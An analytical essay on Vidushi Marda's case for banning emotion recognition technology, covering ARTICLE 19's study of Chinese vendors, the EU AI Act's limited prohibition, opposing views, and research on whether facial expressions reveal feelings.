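# Vidushi Marda's case for banning emotion recognition technology, and the EU AI Act

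## What emotion recognition is, and how Marda came to oppose it

Emotion recognition is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as the face, voice, movement or heart rate. Employers use it to screen job applicants, schools to check whether pupils are paying attention, and police to pick out people who seem suspicious. The technology grew out of affective computing, a branch of computer science concerned with machines that register and respond to human feeling. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer and researcher, has argued that governments should ban it outright. She made the case at length in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market that she and the researcher Shazeda Ahmed wrote for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical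 and safety purposes, and leaves most other uses legal under conditions.

### From a face to a word

To build an emotion recognition system that works from a camera, developers first collect many pictures or clips of faces. People then label each one with the word that seems to fit it from a short list, such as anger, fear or joy. Some developers instead ask actors to pull a given expression and use the instruction as the label. A machine-learning program uses these labelled faces to adjust the model's internal numbers until the model can take a new face and produce the word that the labellers would probably have chosen.

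In *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the steps the finished product follows. The software first finds a face in the image. It then locates landmarks on the face, such as the end of the nose and the eyebrows, and in video it also tracks their movement to identify which muscle groups are contracting. Finally, it assigns the expression to a category. Some algorithms use a few basic categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise), and others use compound ones, such as "happily surprised" or "sadly angry". A voice system follows the same steps but uses a microphone instead of a camera and analyses pitch, volume and tone instead of facial landmarks.

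The user often sees a score for each word, or a simpler output based on the scores. CM Cross, a Chinese company, sells interrogation software with a "tension index" whose outputs, according to ARTICLE 19, include "normal", "moderate attention" and "additional inspection suggested". Somebody then acts on the output. For example, an officer asks more questions, or a call centre passes an angry customer to a human agent.

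Suppose the software gives a frowning student a score of 0.8 for anger. If labellers supplied the training data, that score is at best an estimate of how likely a labeller would have been to write "anger" under such a face. The teacher wants to know how likely the student is to be angry. The two numbers agree only if the labels are a good guide to what the people in the pictures felt, which the labellers usually had no way to find out. A student may frown because the text is hard or the print is small. When a developer reports that a model is 90% accurate on a test set labelled in the same way, the figure measures agreement with the labellers, and more training data can raise it without making the model better at detecting what the student feels. Developers can reduce this problem by asking people what they felt and training on the answers, though people also misjudge their own feelings and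 sometimes give the answer they think the questioner wants.

The EDPS lists several reasons a face may not reliably show what a person feels. A face may mix two emotions felt at once or show an expression with no emotion behind it, and some emotions never reach the face. Sarcasm and social convention make expressions even harder to interpret. Even a correct label leaves out the cause of the emotion. A traveller who looks afraid at a border, for example, may have something to hide or may dislike flying. The EDPS warns that users usually treat the results as facts and use them in decisions, when they could treat them as a reason to find out more.

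People often confuse emotion recognition with facial recognition, since both may run on the same camera. Facial recognition establishes who someone is, either by checking a face against one stored record, as when a phone unlocks, or by searching for it among many. A passport or a birth certificate can usually settle whether the result is right, but no document can show what a person was feeling at a given moment. In *Not Just Privacy*, an essay on the Indian market, Marda (2023) discussed start-ups that offered employers software said to detect "dark" personality traits in applicants. She argued that an applicant whom the system marked as temperamental might find it impossible to prove or disprove the verdict.

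Measuring a bodily state differs from inferring an emotion. A watch that counts heartbeats reports a quantity that a doctor can check with better equipment. It becomes an emotion recognition device when software converts the pulse into "sad" or "bored". That conversion is doubtful because fear, delight and climbing stairs all raise the pulse. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, a set of worked examples for companies applying the AI Act, makes a similar distinction. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate and voice counts as emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the result. A car system that detects a driver falling asleep does not, because the Commission treats fatigue as a physical state. A broadcaster's device that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera is also excluded, because a smile is visible and the device infers nothing about the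 feeling behind it.

### Basic Emotion Theory and micro-expressions

To infer a feeling from a label, a vendor needs a theory of how the two connect. The usual one is Basic Emotion Theory, which draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's work from the 1960s onwards. It holds that people in all cultures share a few distinct emotions, each with its own characteristic facial expression. Ekman held that people from different societies could reliably tell one another's emotional states from these expressions.

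If the theory were true, it would justify most of what developers do. A short list of labels would be enough, because emotions would be few and distinct. A labeller's choice would be decent evidence of what the person in the picture felt, and a company could train a model on faces in one country and sell it in another. Marda regards the theory as the foundation of emotion recognition in general. Some systems, however, don't use a list of emotions and instead rate faces on scales from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. These systems don't require emotions to be few and distinct, but they still depend on a reliable link between outward signs and inner state.

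Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen added the idea of the micro-expression, a very brief facial movement said to reveal an emotion that a person is hiding. The reasoning is that people cannot fully control their faces, so the real feeling shows for a fraction of a second, which Ekman and Friesen called "involuntary emotional leakage". This idea appealed to security agencies. From 2007 the United States trained airport officers to watch passengers for suspicious behaviour and expressions. Researchers at Chinese police academies have since proposed using high-resolution cameras for this, on the theory that a person planning a crime feels guilt and cannot keep it entirely off the face. Systems built to catch micro-expressions try to detect feelings that people compose their faces to keep private, which is one reason an organisation devoted to free speech took an interest.

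### Marda and ARTICLE 19

ARTICLE 19 is a London-based human rights organisation named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects freedom of opinion and expression. It campaigns for people's freedom to speak and their right to obtain information from those in power. It sees emotion recognition as a threat to free expression partly because people who know that a camera may mark them as "suspicious" or "inattentive" have a reason to perform the approved expression. The organisation counts this pressure to conform as a chilling effect on speech. The pressure exists whether or not the software works, because people may believe that it does or fear those who believe it. ARTICLE 19 adds that freedom of expression includes the freedom to say nothing, which a machine undermines if its operator claims to extract a feeling that the person chose not to share. It also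 treats privacy as a precondition of free expression, since people under constant observation speak less freely.

Marda came to the subject from internet policy. She worked on network neutrality and online expression at the Centre for Internet and Society before joining ARTICLE 19, where, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Vidushi Marda* profile, she led research on the human rights implications of machine learning. She was the main author of an ARTICLE 19 report on artificial intelligence, privacy and free expression. In an interview about the report from around 2018 (Jackson, *Forum Q&A*), she was already uneasy about software said to predict a person's mood from the way they type. She worried then about profiling that nobody could see or contest. A guess about a customer's mood might be used in an insurance quote or a credit score, and the customer might never find out.

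At that stage she mostly proposed regulatory remedies: legal safeguards, work inside the bodies that set technical standards, and systems whose decisions people could examine. But she also told Jackson that the debate took the effectiveness of AI techniques too much for granted, and that people should ask whether a given technique works and whether anyone should use it at all. Face-matching systems can be improved and regulated in response to those questions, but asking them about emotion recognition moved her towards supporting a ban.

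*Emotional Entanglement* appeared in January 2021. Marda was by then a senior programme officer at ARTICLE 19, and Ahmed was a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. Working largely from Chinese-language academic papers, news reports and company websites, they examined 27 companies selling to police forces, schools and the driving sector. They concluded that no one should design, develop, sell or use the technology. They chose China for the size of its market and its capacity to export. They also wanted to act early, because campaigners against facial recognition had spoken out only after the cameras were widespread. According to the Taipei Times (2021), Marda told the press that the systems should be banned for their "racist foundations and fundamental incompatibility with human rights".

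She has since left ARTICLE 19. By August 2023 she was signing her work as co-executive director of REAL ML, a nonprofit that tries to turn research on algorithmic accountability into practical interventions. An undated Data & Society profile, *Vidushi Marda*, lists the same post, describes her as an independent lawyer and mentions her part in advocacy on the EU's AI Act.

### The AI Act in outline

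The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws like the AI Act. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each prepare an amended version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in a closed negotiation called a trilogue to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve before it becomes law. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, three months after Marda and Ahmed's study came out, and the final regulation is dated 13 June 2024. Campaigners had chances to influence the law at every stage, though the trilogue was the hardest for outsiders to follow. The Commission has since been issuing guidelines to companies and national authorities on how it interprets the law, but the courts have the final say on what it means.

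The Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that pose greater risks. It prohibits some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in education, which are listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the provision. Emotion recognition that falls outside the prohibition is generally classed as high-risk, which means it is legal if its provider and user meet duties on testing, documentation and oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system must also inform the people exposed to it. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June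 13, 2024*, describes this transparency duty as a separate category, though a product can be both high-risk and subject to it. Software that fits none of these categories, such as a spam filter, carries few obligations under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of that part of the AI Act, defines an emotion recognition system as any AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data that results from "specific technical processing" and relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Act gives facial images and fingerprints as examples. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarifies what counts as an emotion. Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Recital 18*, lists happiness, anger, shame, contempt and amusement among others,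 and excludes pain and fatigue.

The EU's general data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The drafters of the AI Act left that condition out of Article 3, although they also wanted the term interpreted in light of the older law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page. The Commission uses the broader definition in its own examples, counting software that judges a caller's anger from their voice as emotion recognition whether or not anyone means to identify the caller.

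ARTICLE 19's definition of emotion recognition and the Act's differ in scope. The Act's definition includes inferring "intentions", which matters for police cameras meant to predict a fight. ARTICLE 19's glossary lacks that word, but it includes spoken and typed words among the inputs to emotion recognition. Under the Act, the rhythm of someone's keystrokes can be biometric data but the text they type is not, so a program that judges an employee's mood purely from the wording of her emails falls outside the legal definition.

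## Marda's argument for a complete ban

Marda argues on scientific grounds that software cannot reliably tell what people feel from their faces or voices, and on legal grounds that using it on them violates their human rights. She and Ahmed set out both arguments in *Emotional Entanglement*, and her later articles and interviews mostly apply them to Europe and India.

### The evidence from China

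Marda and Ahmed began by searching two Chinese academic databases for papers on emotion recognition, micro-expressions and affective computing. A Chinese company directory listed 19 firms working on emotion recognition, and they kept the eight whose products fitted the three uses they planned to study: public security, driving and education. Papers and news reports about those eight led them to 19 more companies. This method is good at showing what companies promise and what police academies hope for, but weaker on what happens in practice, because much of the material comes from vendors and Marda and Ahmed do not describe interviewing pupils or suspects themselves. ARTICLE 19 concedes, for example, that it could not tell whether some of the security company Alpha Hawkeye's pilot projects at stations and airports used emotion recognition or only facial recognition.

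The best-documented case is Hangzhou No. 11, a secondary school. In May 2018 it unveiled a classroom system it had developed with Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras. The cameras scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software sorted each face into one of seven categories, such as fear, happiness or neutral, and registered six behaviours, such as reading or raising a hand. It then graded pupils A, B or C. Twenty minutes into a lesson, a screen near the teacher's desk showed the names of inattentive pupils for three minutes. Monitors in the corridors displayed how many pupils were making "sour faces".

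One pupil said afterwards, "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class". Others stopped taking the system seriously after noticing that attentive classmates sometimes got a C. In spring 2019 the vice principal announced that the school no longer assessed facial expressions, although the cameras still detected heads resting on desks and produced scores. The episode supports Marda's view that surveillance can change behaviour even when it is inaccurate. It also shows a limit of her remedy, because a ban on emotion recognition would have removed the part the school gave up anyway and left posture scoring in place.

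The police tools are more troubling. Marda and Ahmed found ten companies selling to public security agencies, several of which sold tools for interrogations. One, Xinktech, wanted to build the "AlphaGo of interrogation", after the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its system tracks 68 points on the face and sorts expressions into eight emotions. Police officers helped the company label more than 2,000 hours of training video. Another firm, Miaodong, said its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% after a local police force shared archived interrogation videos. The figure means little because the footage does not show what the suspect felt.

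A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China shows how police might use the method. An investigator mentions people and objects connected with the crime, watches the suspect's face for micro-expressions, and treats any word that provokes one as a clue. The paper presented this as an answer to a legal reform under which nobody could be forced to prove their own guilt, since suspects often stayed silent when questioned. EmoKit, another vendor, similarly told police that stricter rules on evidence meant they urgently needed new technology.

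Some driving products look milder, such as a Great Wall Motors car that played livelier music when it classified a reporter testing it as angry. However, the insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that analyzes drivers' faces to predict how risky they are, and researchers at a highway institute proposed cameras at toll booths to pick out likely fare dodgers. The researchers imagined sharing the resulting records with the Ministry of Public Security, though Marda and Ahmed found no sign that anyone had built the system.

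Based on this evidence, ARTICLE 19 asked the international community to ban the conception, design, development, deployment, sale, import and export of emotion recognition. Until then, it said, companies should tell people when the technology affects them and give them a way to complain. In an interview for OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies*, Marda and Ahmed extended the demand to experiments and testing, and noted that most past technology bans came from international agreements.

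The demand covers trade because Chinese firms had already sold facial recognition widely abroad and were proposing technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A standard adopted there can shape products in many countries. Marda and Ahmed found little immediate interest among the 27 companies in exporting emotion recognition. But within two months, the Taipei Times reported that security services in Thailand and some African countries used a system from Taigusys, one of the 27. The system's labels for people included "Uighur".

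### Three assumptions

According to Marda and Ahmed, anyone who sells or uses emotion recognition assumes that facial expressions are universal, that they reveal what a person feels, and that the inference is reliable enough to act on. They call all three assumptions discredited, citing a 2019 review of about 1,000 scientific papers, among other work.

Vendors could give up the assumption that expressions are universal by training a separate model for each country, but they would still need the assumption that expressions reveal feelings. Some Chinese developers already want datasets of "Chinese faces", though ARTICLE 19 replies that these may still neglect most of China's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups. How reliable an inference must be depends on the decision. A guess that is right two times in three may be good enough for choosing a song in a car, but it is far too unreliable to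 justify detaining someone. Marda considers these inferences too unreliable for any purpose, though her most persuasive examples involve police and schools.

### The rights at stake

Marda and Ahmed start from human dignity, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, treats as the source of all other rights. They argue that emotion recognition violates dignity because it sorts people into arbitrary categories about the most personal parts of their lives. In effect, the operator's label replaces the person's own account of how she feels.

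Emotion recognition reduces privacy because developers need recordings of many people to train a system, and operators must also record everyone they use it on, often without those people's knowledge. Even a system that does not identify anyone can help confirm a person's identity when an operator combines it with other tools, which makes it harder to stay anonymous.

The threat to free expression comes mainly from the chilling effect. Chen Wei, the founder of Taigusys, described this effect as an advantage of his company's systems, which cover about 300 Chinese prisons and detention facilities. He said that prisoners who know about the monitoring "won't consciously try to violate certain rules". Protesters face a related risk because police, who can already use cameras to identify people in a crowd, could also use emotion recognition to guess who is angry and might turn violent. ARTICLE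 19 bases this concern on other kinds of surveillance and offers no case of police using emotion recognition at a demonstration.

The covenant also protects anyone facing a criminal charge from being "compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". ARTICLE 19 argues that interrogation software defeats this protection by drawing signs of guilt from a suspect who has chosen to say nothing. The software turns a twitch into a claim about the suspect's state of mind. Such a claim is much closer than a fingerprint to the testimony that the right to silence lets people withhold. Police might object that many legal systems let officers take fingerprints or blood from a silent suspect, but a fingerprint shows only that someone touched an object.

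Discrimination arises because a system compares each person with a norm, and is more likely to mislabel people whose expressions differ from it because of culture or disability. ARTICLE 19 asks how a pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder would fare under a system that scores attentiveness, and reports that no company had explained this. Correct labels can also lead to discrimination. Members of a minority whom border guards often stop may well be more nervous in the queue, so using a camera to flag nervousness will lead guards to single them out again.

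### How the science enters the legal test

Governments may limit most of these rights in some circumstances. An interference with privacy is lawful if it is provided by law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A camera at a railway station that flags travellers who look nervous could meet the first two conditions, since a parliament could authorise it by statute and preventing crime is a legitimate aim. Legislators can therefore fix the frequent lack of a legal basis that ARTICLE 19 criticises. Necessity is harder to show. ARTICLE 19 interprets it strictly in *When bodies become data* (2021), a policy paper on biometric technologies: the technology must be indispensable to the aim, and nothing less intrusive would achieve it.

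A camera that cannot distinguish fear of arrest from fear of missing a train does little to prevent crime, so it cannot be necessary for preventing it. It is also disproportionate, because it intrudes on every traveller for almost no benefit. Marda used similar reasoning when Chen suggested that technology could have prevented a security guard in Guangxi from stabbing 41 people in 2020. She answered that video surveillance has little connection with safety, and that she did not see how real-time feedback "would fix violence".

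ARTICLE 19 concludes that emotion recognition "can never meet" these tests. In the same policy paper, it calls on states to prohibit facial recognition by default but allows exceptions for specific, justified purposes. Both technologies intrude on privacy and can deter people from speaking or protesting. The main difference is that facial recognition can sometimes do what its users want. ARTICLE 19's absolute conclusion about emotion recognition therefore depends heavily on the scientific claim.

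### Why Marda rejects regulation

Marda told Politico that emotion recognition had no ethical uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* (2021). On that view, rules on testing or documentation cannot help, because they would allow an illegitimate practice to continue. She developed the point in February 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, in an article with Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. They argued that training the systems to be more accurate is futile because the systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do".

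This goes further than the 2019 review on which Marda relies. The review found that scientists know very little about how facial movements express emotion, and that reading feelings from the face alone is at best incomplete. Those findings justify refusing to use today's products for serious decisions, but they don't establish that no system could ever succeed, such as one that combined the face with speech and knowledge of the situation. Marda would have to answer that such a system's output is still a guess about a private state that nobody can check.

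That answer leads to her second reason, which concerns remedies. She argues that people cannot disprove what the system concludes about their feelings. Marda made this point at a conference session on the workplace, according to *Give a smile, get a smile!* (2021), an account of the session by the non-profit ECNL. Marda and Jakubowska add that the authority operating the system then decides what is true, and that this increases the power employers already have over workers and border guards have over migrants.

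This argument is consistent with Marda's view that scientists have disproved the technology's claims. Researchers can ask a thousand people what they felt and show that a product is often wrong, even if none of those people can overturn her own result. But a regulator could also measure error rates across a group, so the argument shows that individual complaints would be a poor safeguard, not that audits would be useless.

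Marda's third reason is that data protection law usually applies too late. It regulates how organisations handle personal data, and so allows them to collect it. In her August 2023 essay on India, Marda called it "ineffective at best" to assume that companies will gather emotional data and then use it responsibly. She thought data protection useful only if it banned the collection, use, sale, transfer and retention of such data. Consent, a common legal basis for collection, is especially weak where people cannot refuse. A technician at Hanwang, which sells classroom cameras in China, said the company advised schools to ask pupils for consent, but that if schools didn't, "there's nothing we can do". Chinese guidelines also waived consent for public safety and criminal investigations, which are what police buy the software for.

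Marda also argues that commercial use prepares the way for state use. In the India essay she recalls that facial recognition once controlled entry to university laboratories and workplaces, and authorities now use it to monitor peaceful protesters. She expects companies that refine emotion recognition on employees to become the only experts on it and to advise governments on whether to buy it. Her example from Uttar Pradesh partly complicates this sequence, because state demand already existed in 2021, when police there asked for cameras that could detect "distressed" women.

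The last reason is timing. Marda told Asher-Schapiro in *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021) that a city already full of cameras can add emotion recognition cheaply. Once that happens, companies have customers to defend and more influence over the rules. This is a good reason to act early, but it supports a temporary halt as well as a permanent ban. ARTICLE 19 asked for a moratorium on biometric technologies in general until governments had put safeguards in place.

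### Testing the argument on its own terms

Marda and Jakubowska maintain that emotion recognition would still violate human dignity "even if we were to discard" the scientific problem. Yet they then call its categories and judgments "arbitrary", a complaint that loses much of its force if the system reads emotions accurately. Accuracy would strengthen the objections based on privacy and silence, because the system would expose what people really feel. It would also make a government that used the system more dangerous, for example by letting it detect insincere applause at a rally.

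Even so, the legal test would no longer rule out every use. An accurate system might be necessary and proportionate in a narrow case, such as a kidnapping investigation under a judge's supervision. To rule out that case, Marda would need a right with no exceptions. One candidate is the freedom to hold opinions, which the covenant protects without the restrictions it permits on expression. Marda mentioned freedom of opinion to Politico, but *Emotional Entanglement* has no section on it. Marda would also have to connect emotions to opinions, since the two are different, although disgust at a leader's portrait may reveal an opinion.

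The scientific claim cannot support a ban alone either. Most countries tolerate horoscopes, which have no better scientific basis. A false reading becomes a human rights matter when someone with power acts on it and the person affected cannot avoid or contest it. These conditions hold in an interrogation room and a compulsory classroom, but less clearly in a private car that uses a reading to change the music. An article on the AI Now Institute's website about Ahmed's findings describes driver monitoring of this kind as "benign".

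The evidence for a ban on every use has other gaps. Marda and Ahmed concentrated on systems that analyse the face because they found these more likely to be used in high-stakes settings. Their scientific sources also deal mainly with faces, so a ban on products that use only the voice or the pulse would need separate evidence. They also left aside medical uses, such as a device meant to help autistic people interpret other people's expressions. The user of such a device may want the help and be free to ignore it, though the people in front of the camera may not have agreed to be analysed.

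Marda fills these gaps with an argument about what she calls a "slippery slope". She told Asher-Schapiro that a school might install cameras to see whether pupils eat nutritious meals, and then convert them to read emotions. Something similar happened at Hangzhou No. 11, which introduced facial recognition for canteen payments in 2017 and later used it to track library loans and report to parents on what their children ate. But the school also withdrew its expression scoring, so expansion is not inevitable. The risk of expansion justifies strict limits on reusing cameras and data, but it is a weaker reason to ban a product that keeps its data on the user's own device.

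A ban on all testing could also prevent researchers from checking vendors' claims, unless the law made an exception for research. Critics have relied on experiments with commercial products, including one in which two systems rated Black basketball players' faces as angrier than those of white players. ARTICLE 19 asks academics both to campaign against testing and to support further research in the field, but it doesn't explain how a law would distinguish testing from research.

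In the India essay, Marda wrote that the use of these systems "should potentially be banned", which is more hesitant than any wording in *Emotional Entanglement*. The essay still calls for an outright ban on collecting the data, and it also proposes measures short of a worldwide ban. She wanted the law to limit what employers may infer about workers with any AI tool, exclude inferences from emotion recognition, and let workers question algorithmic management or opt out of it. An employer could not avoid the limits on inference by showing that its software had become accurate, because the law would restrict what the employer may try to find out.

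## The case against a complete ban, and the evidence on whether the technology works

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposes Marda's position most directly. He thinks emotion recognition is useful and that legislators should have it tested instead of banning it. Others accept much of Marda's criticism but would still allow a few uses, mainly in medicine and research. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about how well the technology works.

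### Castro's defence

Castro, in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, attacks the campaign that ARTICLE 19 and other groups ran for a prohibition in the AI Act. He writes that the technology "frequently works but has many limitations". A smile can mean joy or veiled scepticism, and people in different cultures show their feelings differently. Castro blames these limits on the complexity of emotions rather than the software. That distinction does little to help a teacher who receives a wrong reading, but his case doesn't require the technology to be perfect. People often misread one another too, and employers still look for staff who can tell an angry customer from a happy one.

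Castro's best examples are people who struggle to identify emotions, whom he puts at about 10% of the population, and people who are blind or have low vision. He mentioned blind users again in a press comment reproduced in ITIF's *AI Isn't Great at Decoding Human Emotions* (2023), in which he also favoured letting private companies develop the technology. He expects businesses that move their services online to need software that adapts to customers' moods, as a good sales clerk does.

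A ban on design and development would stop anyone from making the aid for blind users, which is a real drawback of Marda's position. Developers could still provide some of the same help with a device that tells its user "she is smiling and looking away" and leaves the interpretation to them. The European Commission does not count detecting a smile as emotion recognition. However, such a device would be less useful to someone who can see the smile but doesn't know what it means.

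### Whether a tool that fails can invade privacy

Castro accuses the critics of contradicting themselves by calling the technology both shockingly invasive, because it reads people's inner feelings, and snake oil, because it cannot read them. He argues that if it doesn't work, it cannot violate anyone's privacy.

On Marda's premises, emotion recognition can be both inaccurate and intrusive, because the intrusion begins before the software produces a reading. A school that wants to score pupils' attention every 30 seconds has to film them throughout the lesson, however poor the scores are.

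The reading can do further harm if someone believes it. If a hiring system marks a calm applicant as hostile, the employer may believe something false about her character and reject her for it, even though the system has exposed no secret of hers. A false sign of guilt in an interrogation could lead to a suspect being jailed.

Castro also treats effectiveness as all or nothing in his dilemma, although he thinks the technology works some of the time. A system that reads 60 people in 100 correctly may expose feelings that some of the 60 wanted to hide. It misjudges the other 40, and the operator cannot tell which people it has misjudged.

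The dilemma does apply to one version of the criticism. ARTICLE 19 objects that interrogation software extracts what a silent suspect has chosen to withhold. If the software cannot detect guilt, it extracts nothing, and the wrong is that police treat a guess as testimony. Campaigners should therefore say which harm they expect from which product.

### Safeguards and partial bans

Some emotion recognition researchers share the scientific doubts but prefer limits to a blanket ban. Elisabeth André, a computing specialist at the University of Augsburg, said no serious researcher would claim to know people's thoughts from their facial movements, according to RTInsights' *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation*. Nuria Oliver of DataPop Alliance wanted a more measured response than the AI Now Institute's call for a ban on using the technology in high-stakes decisions. Rosalind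 Picard, the computer scientist who founded affective computing, also favours safeguards.

According to researchers cited in the same article, software needs other signals besides the face, such as heart rate and posture. Adding them may well improve the readings, but it also means collecting more intimate data from everyone the system monitors. A patient who chooses to wear a sensor may accept this, but a job applicant would find it hard to refuse.

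European bodies proposed different limits on emotion recognition in the first half of 2021. In January, a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021). The committee wanted states to prohibit linking "affect recognition" from face images to decisions such as hiring, access to insurance and education. These were only examples, and the passage contains no exception. The preceding paragraph says states may allow the use of facial recognition to determine traits such as skin colour or health if the law provides safeguards against discrimination, but that exception does not extend to emotions. Because the proposed prohibition focuses on the link between a reading and a decision, it leaves room for uses where nothing of consequence follows.

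In the EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (June 2021), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said that the law should prohibit it except for "health or research purposes". They gave the example of patients for whom emotion recognition is important, and required safeguards in every case. The opinion's summary omits the exceptions, which makes the authorities' position look closer to a complete ban than it was.

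The authorities also recommended banning AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and cited the polygraph. A company could avoid that ban by proving that its product works, but not the recommended ban on emotion recognition, which, like Marda's argument, did not depend on accuracy.

Their two exceptions deal with the weakest parts of Marda's proposal. A research exception would let scientists check vendors' claims. A health exception could cover some of the uses the EDPS lists elsewhere, such as detecting depression in elderly people and preventing suicide. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the psychologist Jeffrey Cohn doubts that software could pick out depressed people on the street, but thinks it could measure the severity of depression during a clinical interview. A clinician there knows the setting and can ask the patient whether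 the result makes sense.

### How often a feeling shows on the face

Marda draws her scientific case largely from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). The five researchers reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to an Association for Psychological Science press release, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They asked whether a scowl, for example, usually appears when people are angry (reliability) and rarely appears when they are not (specificity). They also asked whether the pattern holds across studies and populations, and whether the original researchers had good evidence that the people were angry at all.

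A meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, covered 76 studies and 4,487 people to measure how reliably people show the facial expression predicted for an emotion. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Software that relied on these expressions to detect an emotion would therefore miss most instances of it.

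Specificity matters more to the person being analyzed, because the software infers anger from a scowl. Most of the studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues had to rely on particular cases, such as two field studies of winning judo fighters. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the fighter said he was.

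The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for an observer to infer a person's emotional state from their face.

Psychologists still argue over how to interpret the data on emotions and facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that an emotion and its full expression co-occurred at an average rate of .13, where 1 would mean that they always appeared together. The figure rose to .23 when they included partial expressions. They also found a correlation of .30 between the strength of the emotion and that of the expression. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

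Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They pointed out that the association was larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in research on personality and social behaviour. They also objected that the meta-analysis had left out studies that tracked the same person over time and, from its main analysis of happiness, studies of amusement. They argued that including these studies would have made the association stronger.

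Both sides can be right because they address different questions. A correlation of .30 is substantial for a theory about how emotions and faces are connected. But it means that differences in facial expression account for only about 9% of the differences in emotion (.30 squared), far too little for judging an individual. The reply by Witkower and colleagues weakens Marda's statement that science has discredited the link between face and feeling, but it barely affects her objection to police and hiring uses.

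The best evidence against Marda on universality comes from a study of six million public videos from 144 countries. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, trained a network to label facial expressions. Other networks identified the context of each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers found that 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts were shared across 12 world regions. Expressions that people associate with awe, for instance, appeared more often in videos of fireworks. Because a network that can see faces might use them to guess the context, the team repeated the test on three million videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the context, and found the same pattern, though it was somewhat weaker.

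This is good evidence that facial behaviour has a lot in common across cultures, so "discredited" is too strong a word for the assumption of universality. It is much weaker evidence for emotion recognition, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". Lisa Feldman Barrett, the 2019 review's lead author, added that the training labels came from English-speaking raters in India, who chose from a list of emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl".

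Cowen and other psychologists have also proposed that people express more than 20 emotions through the voice and body as well as the face, and that expression varies with culture and situation. If they are right, products that sort faces into six or seven categories are too crude, but a more detailed system might do better.

### What tests of the software measure

Castro wants government laboratories such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test products or hold open competitions. Independent tests would improve on vendors' own figures, as long as the laboratory could check the results against something better than labellers' opinions. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that developers of several recognition tools assumed that facial expressions match feelings while psychologists were still debating whether they do.

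The labelling method can create agreement about which emotion a face shows. People match faces to emotions reliably when researchers give them words to choose from, but much less so when they have to supply the word themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. A company can therefore report high accuracy partly because it gave labellers a short list. Acted expressions cause a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues compared studies of posed and spontaneous faces and found that people come closer to the textbook expressions when they pose. A model trained and tested on actors may do well in tests but worse on people who aren't acting.

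Self-reports are a better standard but still imperfect, so it is hard for a vendor to prove that a product works, or for a critic to prove that no product ever could.

Tests against labels can also hide bias. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, and she describes the results in The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*. Across 400 photographs, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. In one pair of portraits, Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly equal scores for smiling, but it scored Collison as 27% angry and Hayward as 0.13% angry.

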